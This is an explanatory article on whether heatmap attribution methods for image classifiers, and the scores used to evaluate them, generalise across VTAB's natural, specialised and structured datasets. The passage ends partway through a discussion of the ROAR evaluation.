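# Testing whether explanation methods for image models generalise across natural, specialised and structured images

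## What is an explanation of an image model?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. An explanation of one of its predictions is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that counted towards the label. Researchers compute heatmaps with attribution methods. They developed most of these methods on everyday photographs, especially those in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. People now apply the same methods to retinal scans, microscope slides and satellite pictures, and to computer-drawn scenes where the task is to count objects or judge a distance. Findings from photographs may not hold for these images, partly because of what the methods compute.

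### Classifier and attribution method as functions

Mathematically, the classifier is a function from $d$ pixel values to $C$ class scores:

$$f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^C$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this field, has $d = 150{,}528$, one number for each pixel and colour channel. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Below, $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on image $x$, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) that the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell. Using the raw score avoids this problem.

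An attribution method is a function that takes a classifier $f$ and one image $x$ and returns a number for each pixel or region. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, write it as $g(f,x)$. Many methods also need a baseline $x'$ that represents "nothing there", often an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, include the baseline in their definition of an attribution because, they argue, blaming a cause always involves comparing it with its absence.

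### Gradients, plain and averaged

If the classifier were linear, $f_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight would show how strongly its pixel moves the score. Real networks are far from linear. Close to a given image, though, a linear function approximates them, and its weights are the partial derivatives of the score. So Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute derivative for each pixel, keeping the largest of the three colour channels:

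$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

Here $i,j$ is the pixel's position and $k$ is the colour channel. The map measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. One backward pass through the network (the same computation that training uses) produces the whole map.

These maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the maps:

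$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_c(x+\epsilon_t)}{\partial x},\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov et al. found that SmoothGrad's maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's value range and changed little beyond 50 samples. They judged this by eye, mostly on ImageNet photographs.

Two of their remarks about displaying gradients matter for other kinds of image. Taking absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background, but it discards useful information on handwritten digits, which are always white on black, because there the sign of the gradient is meaningful. They also warned about the common practice of multiplying the gradient by the pixel value. If black has the value 0, the product is 0 everywhere on a black ball, so the map can't highlight the ball against a white background,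 however much the classifier depends on it.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures only how the score responds to small changes in the input, so it is zero wherever the score is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the variable gets no credit, although it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

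Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The scores then satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, and the variable in the flat example receives its full score of 1. But the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, so the black ball scores zero here too if the baseline is black.

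### Grad-CAM

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) pass an image through layers of small learned filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording where in the image its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on the feature maps $A^k$ of a late layer instead of on the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per map, adds the maps up with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

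$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

The resulting map is specific to the class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map highlights the cat. But the map is coarse. In the original paper's networks, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the picture, so details smaller than a cell cannot appear as separate shapes. The final step also removes evidence against the class.

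### Covering things up: occlusion, Shapley values and LIME

Another family needs no access to the network's insides. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a region $U$, the occlusion score is the drop

$$\phi_U=f_c(x)-f_c\big(x\odot(1-m_U)+\bar x\odot m_U\big)$$

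in the form that *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses. The mask $m_U$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\bar x$ supplies the fill value, here grey. RISE, a relative of occlusion, hides many random parts at once, thousands of times over, and gives each pixel the average class score of the images in which it stayed visible.

Removing one region at a time misses redundancy. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "car", covering one changes nothing, and both wheels score zero. The Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, deals with this by trying every combination. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features (pixels or regions) and $v(S)$ the class score when only the features in $S$ are visible. Then

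$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when $i$ is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed one by one. Occlusion measures this change only when $i$ is revealed last. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the features' values add up to the total change in output, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game.

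The theorem guarantees unique scores only for a given $v$, and choosing $v$ means deciding what a hidden feature looks like. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the visible features, and call the resulting scores SHAP values. That expectation is hard to compute for images, so software usually replaces the hidden features with reference content. An exact calculation also needs $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. In practice, people group pixels into regions and evaluate only a sample of the subsets.

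LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), takes a similar approach using regression. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes the procedure for images. An algorithm first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels. The software then makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels painted over in a reference colour, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the class score from which superpixels were visible, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns exactly the Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, with all masks included and no penalty on complexity. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and don't produce exact Shapley values.

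### Relevance propagation and attention maps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and hands it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j,\qquad z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. If a neuron has relevance 8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, those inputs receive relevance 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. Variants change the division rule, for instance by adding a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability.

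The theory papers disagree on whether LRP scores depend only on what a network computes or also on how it is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks with identical outputs can receive different scores, so LRP does not, in general, depend only on what is computed. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as free of this problem under standard rules, but the exception is narrower. In ReLU networks without bias terms, a common LRP rule reduces to gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

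Vision transformers, the main rival to CNNs, cut the image into patches and represent each as a vector called a token. In every layer each token takes in information from the others, and a matrix $A$ of attention weights sets the proportions. It is tempting to display those weights as the explanation. Attention rollout combines them across layers,

$$R_L=\tfrac12(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

where the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the connections that carry each token forward unchanged. The heatmap is the row belonging to the class token, an extra token from which the network reads its prediction. Nothing in the formula mentions a class. As *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) notes, plain rollout gives the same map whichever class or word one asks about, so "cat" and "dog" share a heatmap.

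Later methods fix this by weighting attention with gradients or by extending LRP to transformers. Attention-based methods also transfer poorly between networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) could compute rollout on only one of the seven transformers in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, because the other six have no class token.

### One small function, several answers

Take a "classifier" with two pixels and one score, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, at the input $(1,2)$, where the score is 2. Let the baseline be $(0,0)$.

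The gradient is $(x_2,x_1)=(2,1)$. For Integrated Gradients, the path runs through the points $(\alpha,2\alpha)$, so the first pixel gets $1\cdot\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=1$ and the second gets $2\cdot\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=1$. Occlusion with fill value 0 gives $(2,2)$, since blanking either pixel reduces the score to 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the pixels can be added. In each order, the pixel added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 2, so each pixel gets 1.

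| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (also SmoothGrad) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion, fill value 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The methods give different answers even though each is applied correctly and the function is fully known. By the gradient, the first pixel matters twice as much as the second, while by Integrated Gradients and occlusion the two matter equally. Moving the baseline to $(1,0)$ shifts all the importance to the second pixel. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues get $(1,0)$ from Integrated Gradients and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ from the Shapley value, and call the preference between them "somewhat subjective".

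Sarpong and Commey, who use the same product function at $(1,1)$, conclude that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and other such choices. That seems slightly too strong. On a linear function with a zero baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give the same result. So when they differ, as they do here, the difference shows that the model's inputs interact or its score saturates, but not which heatmap is right.

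### Three claims behind "this method generalises"

When an explanation method does well on photographs, a claim that it generalises to X-rays could be about rank, quality or a finding. Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others.

Rank transfer means that the order of methods carries over. For example, if Grad-CAM beat LIME on photographs, it also beats LIME on X-rays. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Nishankar and colleagues used it to compare rankings across networks on the same 1,000 photographs. They ranked methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings for eight networks had an average correlation of 0.35, so the order can change even when the images stay the same. Grad-CAM ranked first on a CNN and last on one of the transformers.

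Quality transfer means that a method is as good in the new domain as in the old, regardless of how other methods perform. A method can rank first and still be poor. For example, when Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM and a sharpened version of it scored higher than every other method, but with weak rank correlations of 0.254 and 0.261. A ranking could therefore stay the same on X-rays while every method in it became useless. It can also change with hardly any loss of quality: on the CNN that Nishankar and colleagues tested, eight of eleven methods scored 0.92 or more out of 1, so close together that a small shift would reorder them.

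The claim about a finding concerns the classifier, and the heatmap is only the instrument used to study it. Zeiler and Fergus concluded from their grey-square experiments that "the model is localizing the objects within the scene" instead of relying on the surroundings. They illustrated this with three images and one network. Whether classifiers of tumours or crops also rely on the object is a separate question, and a perfectly accurate attribution method could give a different answer for each classifier.

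An explanation can reveal a real fault that is specific to one set of training pictures, as Selvaraju and colleagues found. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 image-search results for each, but its accuracy was only 82 per cent on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women, so the network had learned a gender stereotype. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

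## What makes an image dataset natural, specialised or structured?

The division of image datasets into natural, specialised and structured comes from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 classification tasks. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues introduced it in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) to compare learned representations, the internal features that a network learns from one set of images and can reuse on another. They did not design it to test explanations, and each image comes with one correct label but no record of which pixels should matter.

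Zhai et al. count a representation as good if it lets a network learn new tasks from few examples. The score of a learning algorithm $A$ with $n$ labelled examples per task is

$$\mathrm{SCORE}_n(A)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim P_T}\;\mathcal{E}_T\big[A(D_T^n)\big]$$

Here $T$ is a task from a wide range $P_T$, $D_T^n$ is its set of $n$ examples, and $\mathcal{E}_T$ measures the resulting classifier's accuracy on new images. Informally, the range covers every task "that a human can solve, from visual input alone". Nobody can sample from this range, so the researchers picked 19 tasks by hand and averaged the accuracy over them, mostly with $n=1{,}000$.

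### The criteria and the tasks

The seven natural tasks use photographs from standard cameras. The four specialised tasks also use images of the world, but taken with specialist equipment. Two use medical images, and two use aerial or satellite images. The eight structured tasks test whether a network can recognise the layout of a scene, and most of their images come from simulated environments.

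Zhai and colleagues turned all 19 tasks into classification so that they could treat them alike. For example, estimating the distance to the nearest car became a choice among four ranges. Because every possible answer has a class score, attribution methods that explain class scores can run on all 19 tasks without modification.

The last two columns below give percentage accuracies from Zhai and colleagues after training on 1,000 examples. The "scratch" network started from random weights, and the "pretrained" network is the same kind of network but was first trained on ImageNet's labels.

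| Group | Dataset | Question | Possible answers | Scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Caltech101 | Which object? | 102 | 37.7 | 89.8 |
| Natural | CIFAR-100 | Which object, in a tiny photograph? | 100 | 11.0 | 54.6 |
| Natural | DTD | Which texture, such as banded or bubbly? | 47 | 23.0 | 65.6 |
| Natural | Flowers102 | Which flower? | 102 | 40.2 | 88.4 |
| Natural | Pets | Which breed of cat or dog? | 37 | 13.3 | 89.1 |
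| Natural | Sun397 | Which kind of scene? | 397 | 3.9 | 34.5 |
| Natural | SVHN | Which digit of a house number? | 10 | 59.3 | 86.3 |
| Specialised | Patch Camelyon | Does this lymph-node tissue contain metastatic cancer? | 2 | 73.5 | 79.7 |
| Specialised | Diabetic Retinopathy | How severe is the disease in this retina? | 5 | 63.1 | 72.6 |
| Specialised | EuroSAT | Which land use, seen by satellite? | 10 | 84.8 | 95.3 |
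| Specialised | Resisc45 | Which place or object, seen from the air? | 45 | 41.6 | 81.0 |
| Structured | CLEVR | How many objects? | 8 | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| Structured | CLEVR | How far away is the nearest object? | 6 | 54.8 | 52.5 |
| Structured | dSprites | How far from left to right is the shape? | 16 | 87.9 | 81.0 |
| Structured | dSprites | At what angle is the shape? | 16 | 37.3 | 47.3 |
| Structured | SmallNORB | From which side does the camera see the toy? | 18 | 20.9 | 32.6 |
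| Structured | SmallNORB | From what height does the camera see the toy? | 9 | 36.9 | 35.8 |
| Structured | DMLab | How far away is the object in the maze, and is its reward positive or negative? | 6 | 35.8 | 42.7 |
| Structured | KITTI | How far away is the nearest vehicle? | 4 | 36.9 | 75.3 |

### What pretraining did for each group

Zhai and colleagues compared 18 ways of preparing a network. In all but one, they first trained the network on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued training all its weights on the new task. Compared with training from scratch, training first on ImageNet's labels raised average accuracy by 45.7 percentage points on the natural tasks, 16.4 on the specialised tasks and 7.5 on the structured tasks, though it lowered accuracy on three of the structured tasks. A much wider search for good training settings reduced these gains to 22, 9 and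 5 points.

The researchers argue that training on labels makes a network insensitive to features that structured tasks need. If the correct label is "dog" wherever the dog stands, for example, training does little to make the network record position. Self-supervised training replaces labels with a puzzle made from the picture itself, such as predicting how far it has been rotated. Zhai and colleagues report that self-supervised networks did slightly better than supervised ones on structured tasks, but their scores with 1,000 examples support this for only two of the four puzzles. Rotation reached 55.5 per cent and "exemplar", in which the network learns to match altered copies of one picture, reached 54.8, against 51.1 for training on ImageNet labels. Two puzzles about the arrangement of small patches reached 46.4 and 44.8. On natural tasks, training on labels did much better, at 72.6 per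 cent against 53.3 for rotation.

Networks trained on labels have since lost that lead. Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, trained a small add-on network, ComBo, that uses the features of a large pretrained network without changing it. With ComBo, the self-supervised network DINOv2 averaged 82.6 per cent on natural tasks, 85.9 on specialised and 65.0 on structured. A network of similar size trained on the labels of a larger version of ImageNet averaged 79.7, 84.5 and 59.5. The gap was again widest on the structured tasks. The two networks also differed in their training images, so the absence of labels may not explain DINOv2's higher scores.

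The group averages also hide large differences between tasks. Within the specialised group, ImageNet labels added 39.4 points on Resisc45 but between 6 and 11 on each of the other three. Resisc45 consists of colour pictures of familiar objects, such as tennis courts and ships, from an unfamiliar angle. (EuroSAT had less room to improve, since the network trained from scratch already got 84.8 per cent right.) KITTI, which shows real street scenes, accounts for almost two thirds of the structured group's total gain. With the wider search for settings, however, KITTI's gain fell from 38.4 points to 10.1, in line with other structured tasks, while Resisc45 still stood out at 22.5.

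In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) examined how much the choice of tasks affects which network ranks first. They ran 32 networks on all 19 tasks and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of networks in the same order. The ranking on the structured group had a correlation of about 0.7 with the ranking on the full benchmark, meaning that they agreed on roughly 85 pairs in 100. The true difference is probably larger, because eight of the 19 tasks in the full benchmark are structured, so the structured group is partly compared with itself. A different network won in each of the three groups, and 12 different networks won at least one of the 19 tasks. The ranking on the CLEVR distance task correlated negatively with the overall ranking.

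Zhai and colleagues had found their own ranking much more stable. When they gave the three groups equal weight, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the original. But reweighting keeps every task in the average, and their 18 methods ranged from worse than training from scratch to very good, so most pairs were easy to order. The result from Dehghani and colleagues is more relevant to choosing between good networks. Both studies rank networks by accuracy, so neither shows whether the ranking of attribution methods also changes.

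### Border cases

Datasets are classed as natural or specialised by the type of camera used, but as structured by the question asked about the images. A dataset can therefore meet two of the criteria. For example, KITTI is footage from a car, and Zhai and colleagues class it as structured because the question is about distance. The same frames would make a natural task if the question were whether a vehicle is a car, van or truck.

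Later researchers have defined the categories differently. *ElaLoRA* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, describes structured tasks as involving "synthetic or controlled environments". KITTI's images of real traffic do not fit that description, and the paper lists the dataset as specialised, though a camera on a car is hardly specialist equipment in the way a microscope is. The benchmark's own code repository, Google Research's *Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB)*, also defines the categories by image source and explains "structured" as "artificial environments". SmallNORB also fits this definition awkwardly, since its images are photographs of real toys.

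SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google's street-view pictures, has also changed category. Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list it as specialised in *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product*. They give no reason, but they add another criterion, that specialised and structured tasks are "less likely to be encountered" in the pretraining of CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text.

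Some evidence suggests that SVHN is unusual among natural tasks. Ramtoula and colleagues tested linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only one final linear layer. It scored 36.0 per cent on SVHN, against 57 to 99 per cent on the other six natural tasks. Full fine-tuning raised the SVHN score to 90.6 per cent, so the low score arose because the frozen features did not make the digits easy to separate, not because the task is especially hard.

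Moving SVHN from the natural group to the specialised group can reverse a conclusion about the two groups. In the original grouping, linear probing averages 73.9 per cent on natural tasks and 79.5 per cent on specialised ones. After the move, the averages are 80.2 and 70.8 per cent. A study that reports only group averages should therefore list the datasets in each group.

More seriously, the mixed criteria make it hard to tell why a method's results differ between datasets. VTAB's naming tasks all use real images, most of its layout tasks use artificial ones, and none of its tasks involves counting cells on a microscope slide. If a heatmap method does well on Pets and badly on CLEVR, either the drawn images or the counting could be responsible. KITTI helps separate the effects of image and task because it combines ordinary photographs with a layout task. CLEVR also helps because its two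 tasks use the same pictures, so any difference between their heatmaps must come from the task or from the network trained on it.

### Properties that matter to a heatmap

For explanation methods, a task's properties are more informative than its group name. The entries below are tendencies that follow mainly from what the tasks require, and every group has exceptions.

| Property | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
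|---|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence lies | Usually on one object; across the whole picture for textures and scenes | In scattered lesions or cells; across the whole picture for land use | On several objects, or in the relation between an object and its surroundings |
| Size of the evidence | Often a large part of the picture | From a few pixels to the whole picture | Often small objects in a large scene |
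| Texture or shape | Both | Often fine texture; shape for buildings and ships | Shape, size and position |
| Meaning of the background | Separate from the object, but often a clue | Healthy tissue for comparison, or no clear background at all | Often plain, but a frame of reference for position and distance |
| Resolution | From 32 pixels a side to over 500 | From 64 pixels a side to high-resolution retinal photographs | From 64 pixels a side to wide frames from a car's camera |
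| Distance from ImageNet photographs | Small | Mostly larger, because the images look different | Large in both image and question; KITTI differs mainly in the question |
| Who can judge the answer | Most people, with some practice | A specialist for medical images; most people for many aerial ones | The program that drew the scene, or the record of how someone took the picture |

Evidence on the texture row is limited. Zhai and colleagues observed that networks trained on patch puzzles, which favour local detail, did slightly better than other self-supervised networks on DTD and on retinal images, and suggested that both tasks depend on local texture. On retinal images, the advantage was about one percentage point with the full training set and disappeared with 1,000 examples.

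The background matters because several attribution methods handle it the same way in every image. In dSprites, each image shows a white shape on a black background, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every background pixel a score of zero. If the task is to predict how far the shape is from the left edge, the heatmap can highlight only the shape, even if the network also uses the space around it. Occlusion has a different problem when it covers part of the image with a grey square. In a photograph, the square may look like an object blocking the view, but on a plain black background it becomes a second shape.

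Resolution determines the smallest thing a heatmap can show. Networks usually take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so software first enlarges or shrinks the original to that size. With a Grad-CAM grid of 14 by 14 cells, each cell covers about 4.6 by 4.6 original pixels of a EuroSAT picture. Each of those pixels represents 10 metres of ground, so a cell is about 46 metres across, which is small enough to pick out a field but not a house. Shrinking is worse because it destroys evidence before the network receives it. If a retinal photograph is 2,240 pixels across, a lesion 10 pixels wide becomes a single pixel, and each Grad-CAM cell covers 160 by 160 original pixels.

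How much a dataset differs from the pretraining images affects heatmaps because it affects the classifier's accuracy. With 1,000 training examples, the pretrained network in VTAB counted CLEVR objects correctly only 41.8 per cent of the time, but identified breeds in Pets correctly 89.1 per cent of the time. A scattered heatmap on CLEVR could therefore be an accurate explanation of a poor classifier. More training data removes much of this difference. With the full set of 70,000 CLEVR images, even the network trained from scratch counted correctly 99.7 per cent of the time. Comparing explanation methods across groups therefore requires classifiers that perform well on each group.

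Zhai and colleagues tested people on six of the tasks, giving them 20 labelled examples per class but no hint about what to look for.

| Task | Group | Random guessing | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Natural | 2.7% | 63.1% |
| DTD | Natural | 2.1% | 64.0% |
| Patch Camelyon | Specialised | 50% | 68.0% |
| EuroSAT | Specialised | 10% | 86.5% |
| DMLab, distance only | Structured | 33.3% | 49.0% |
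| CLEVR, counting | Structured | 12.5% | 99.0% |

The raters' accuracy differed sharply between the two specialised tasks, and just as much between the structured ones. They recognised land use in satellite images more reliably than pet breeds, but did only moderately better than guessing at detecting cancer. They counted CLEVR's objects almost perfectly but had trouble judging distances in the DMLab maze, although the simulator that produced the maze can supply the exact answer. Judging a heatmap is harder than judging a label. To check a heatmap of a tissue slide by eye, a person must know which cells indicate cancer, as well as whether cancer is present.

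## How are explanations scored?

Researchers can score heatmaps with formulas instead of checking them by eye. Most of these scores are indirect because no one has a record of which pixels an ordinary trained network used. To measure faithfulness, researchers alter part of the image and check whether the classifier's output changes as the heatmap implies. Other scores measure robustness, localisation, or how concentrated the heatmap is. Each score relies on an assumption about the images, and several of these assumptions suit photographs better than scans or drawn shapes.

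### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two most familiar faithfulness scores together with their attribution method. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest and records the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. If it does this in $K$ equal steps and the confidences are $p_0,\dots,p_K$, the score is the area under the curve:

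$$\mathrm{Deletion}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

Suppose the confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 as four equal regions are removed. The area under the confidence curve is $(0.7+0.35+0.15+0.075)/4\approx0.32$. A worse heatmap might rank the same regions in an order that gives 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, for an area of about 0.58. A lower area is better because removing the important pixels first should make the confidence fall early. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher area is better.

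The area also depends on the classifier. If every confidence in the first example were half as large, the score would be 0.16, even though the heatmap ranked the regions in the same order. The number of classes matters too. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports a best deletion score of 0.120 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, LIME scored 0.051, which looks far better than 0.120 but was well behind the leading methods' 0.014. A classifier choosing among ten digits gives even a blank picture the right label about one time in ten, so scores on MNIST can hardly fall much below 0.1. Deletion scores alone therefore can't show that a method works better on one dataset than on another.

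*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper heatmaps score better on deletion and more spread-out ones score better on insertion. It recommends deletion because that test starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black picture far from anything the network has seen. But this advantage applies only to the early part of the curve, because deletion ends with an equally black picture.

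### What replaces a removed pixel?

Like occlusion, the deletion score replaces each removed pixel with a fill value. The score relies on the assumption that confidence falls because evidence was removed, not because the fill added something new. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, since a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph pasted onto a plain canvas as a balloon.

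The severity of the problem depends on the images. In a photograph, a black patch is an artificial hole that no camera would record. In an X-ray, air looks dark, so a black patch over the chest can resemble a pocket of air, which may be a sign of disease. In dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on black backgrounds, the patch looks the same as the background.

Deleting part of a shape can make another valid shape. For example, trimming the border of a large square gives a smaller square. If black fill covers the left half of a square 20 pixels wide, what remains is a rectangle whose centre is 5 pixels further right. When the question is how far the shape is from the left edge, the correct answer has changed. The classifier's confidence in the old answer should then fall because the picture now contains good evidence for a new one.

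Even a fill value of zero is ambiguous. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) defines removal as setting the chosen pixels to 0, but software often subtracts the dataset's average colour before passing an image to the network, and then 0 means average grey instead of black.

The usual alternatives to black have their own weaknesses, which follow from how each kind of image looks:

| Fill | White shape on black | Chest X-ray | Photograph |
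|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Matches the background | Resembles air | Makes an artificial hole |
| Average colour | Makes a grey patch found nowhere in the data | Makes a flat patch without tissue structure | Makes a grey hole |
| Blur | Softens the outline but keeps the position | Hides fine detail but keeps large organs | Hides texture but keeps colours and layout |
| Values from neighbouring pixels | Rebuilds the inside of a shape, or erases the whole shape | Can replace a small lesion with the tissue around it | Works for sky, less well for fur |

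Petsiuk and colleagues used a different fill for each score. For insertion, they started from a blurred picture because blur avoids sharp edges. For deletion, they used a constant colour because a good classifier can guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The two scores therefore differ in more than whether pixels are added or removed, and a method's success on only one of them may come from the fill.

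### Performance information curves

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, built a pair of scores around blur. A program blurs the whole picture and then sharpens the regions with the highest attribution first. If $B(x)$ is the blurred picture and $m_t$ marks the regions restored by step $t$, the network receives

$$z_t=m_t\odot x+(1-m_t)\odot B(x)$$

The horizontal axis of the curve is the information in $z_t$, estimated as its compressed file size divided by that of the original image. The vertical axis is either accuracy or the confidence ratio $p_c(z_t)/p_c(x)$. The score is again the area under the curve, and higher is better. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size over the number of pixels because a few pixels along an edge can convey more than a large smooth area. Counting pixels would also favour grainy maps over connected regions.

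The method assumes that blurring removes the evidence the network uses. Blurring mostly removes the evidence for a dog's breed, but a blurred white shape is still in the same place and a blurred forest is still green. If the network can answer from the blurred picture, every heatmap gets a high score. The score of a random heatmap also varies between networks. On ImageNet, it was 0.445 with one network and 0.278 with another, compared with 0.760 and 0.720 for the best methods.

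Kowsar and colleagues classify these curves as localisation scores, although they are calculated without a marked region. Kapishnikov and colleagues, however, found that the curves ranked methods in much the same order as localisation tests did on ImageNet, and suggested using them as a substitute when no one has outlined the objects. This result does not show whether the substitution works when the evidence is spread over a whole retina or landscape.

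### Retraining the network: ROAR

If a network has never seen pictures with holes, it may fail on them whatever the holes conceal. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training a new network on damaged pictures. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
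2. Replace the top $t$ per cent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy after retraining means a better heatmap, since the removed pixels must have held information that the new network could not find elsewhere. To show why retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained network reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the altered pictures being unlike its training data rather than from lost information.

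Retraining takes a lot of computation. The study produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may use evidence that the original did not. If two regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network used only one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend testing several removal levels, so that a sudden drop can reveal the redundancy.

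### How the shape of a hole gives away the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a subtler flaw in ROAR, which is that the position of the replaced pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap highlights the object, ROAR replaces it with a visible patch, and the new network learns to infer the answer from the patch's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score. The dSprites position task is almost identical to this example.

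In the notation of information theory, where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another, Rong and colleagues split the outcome into three terms:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

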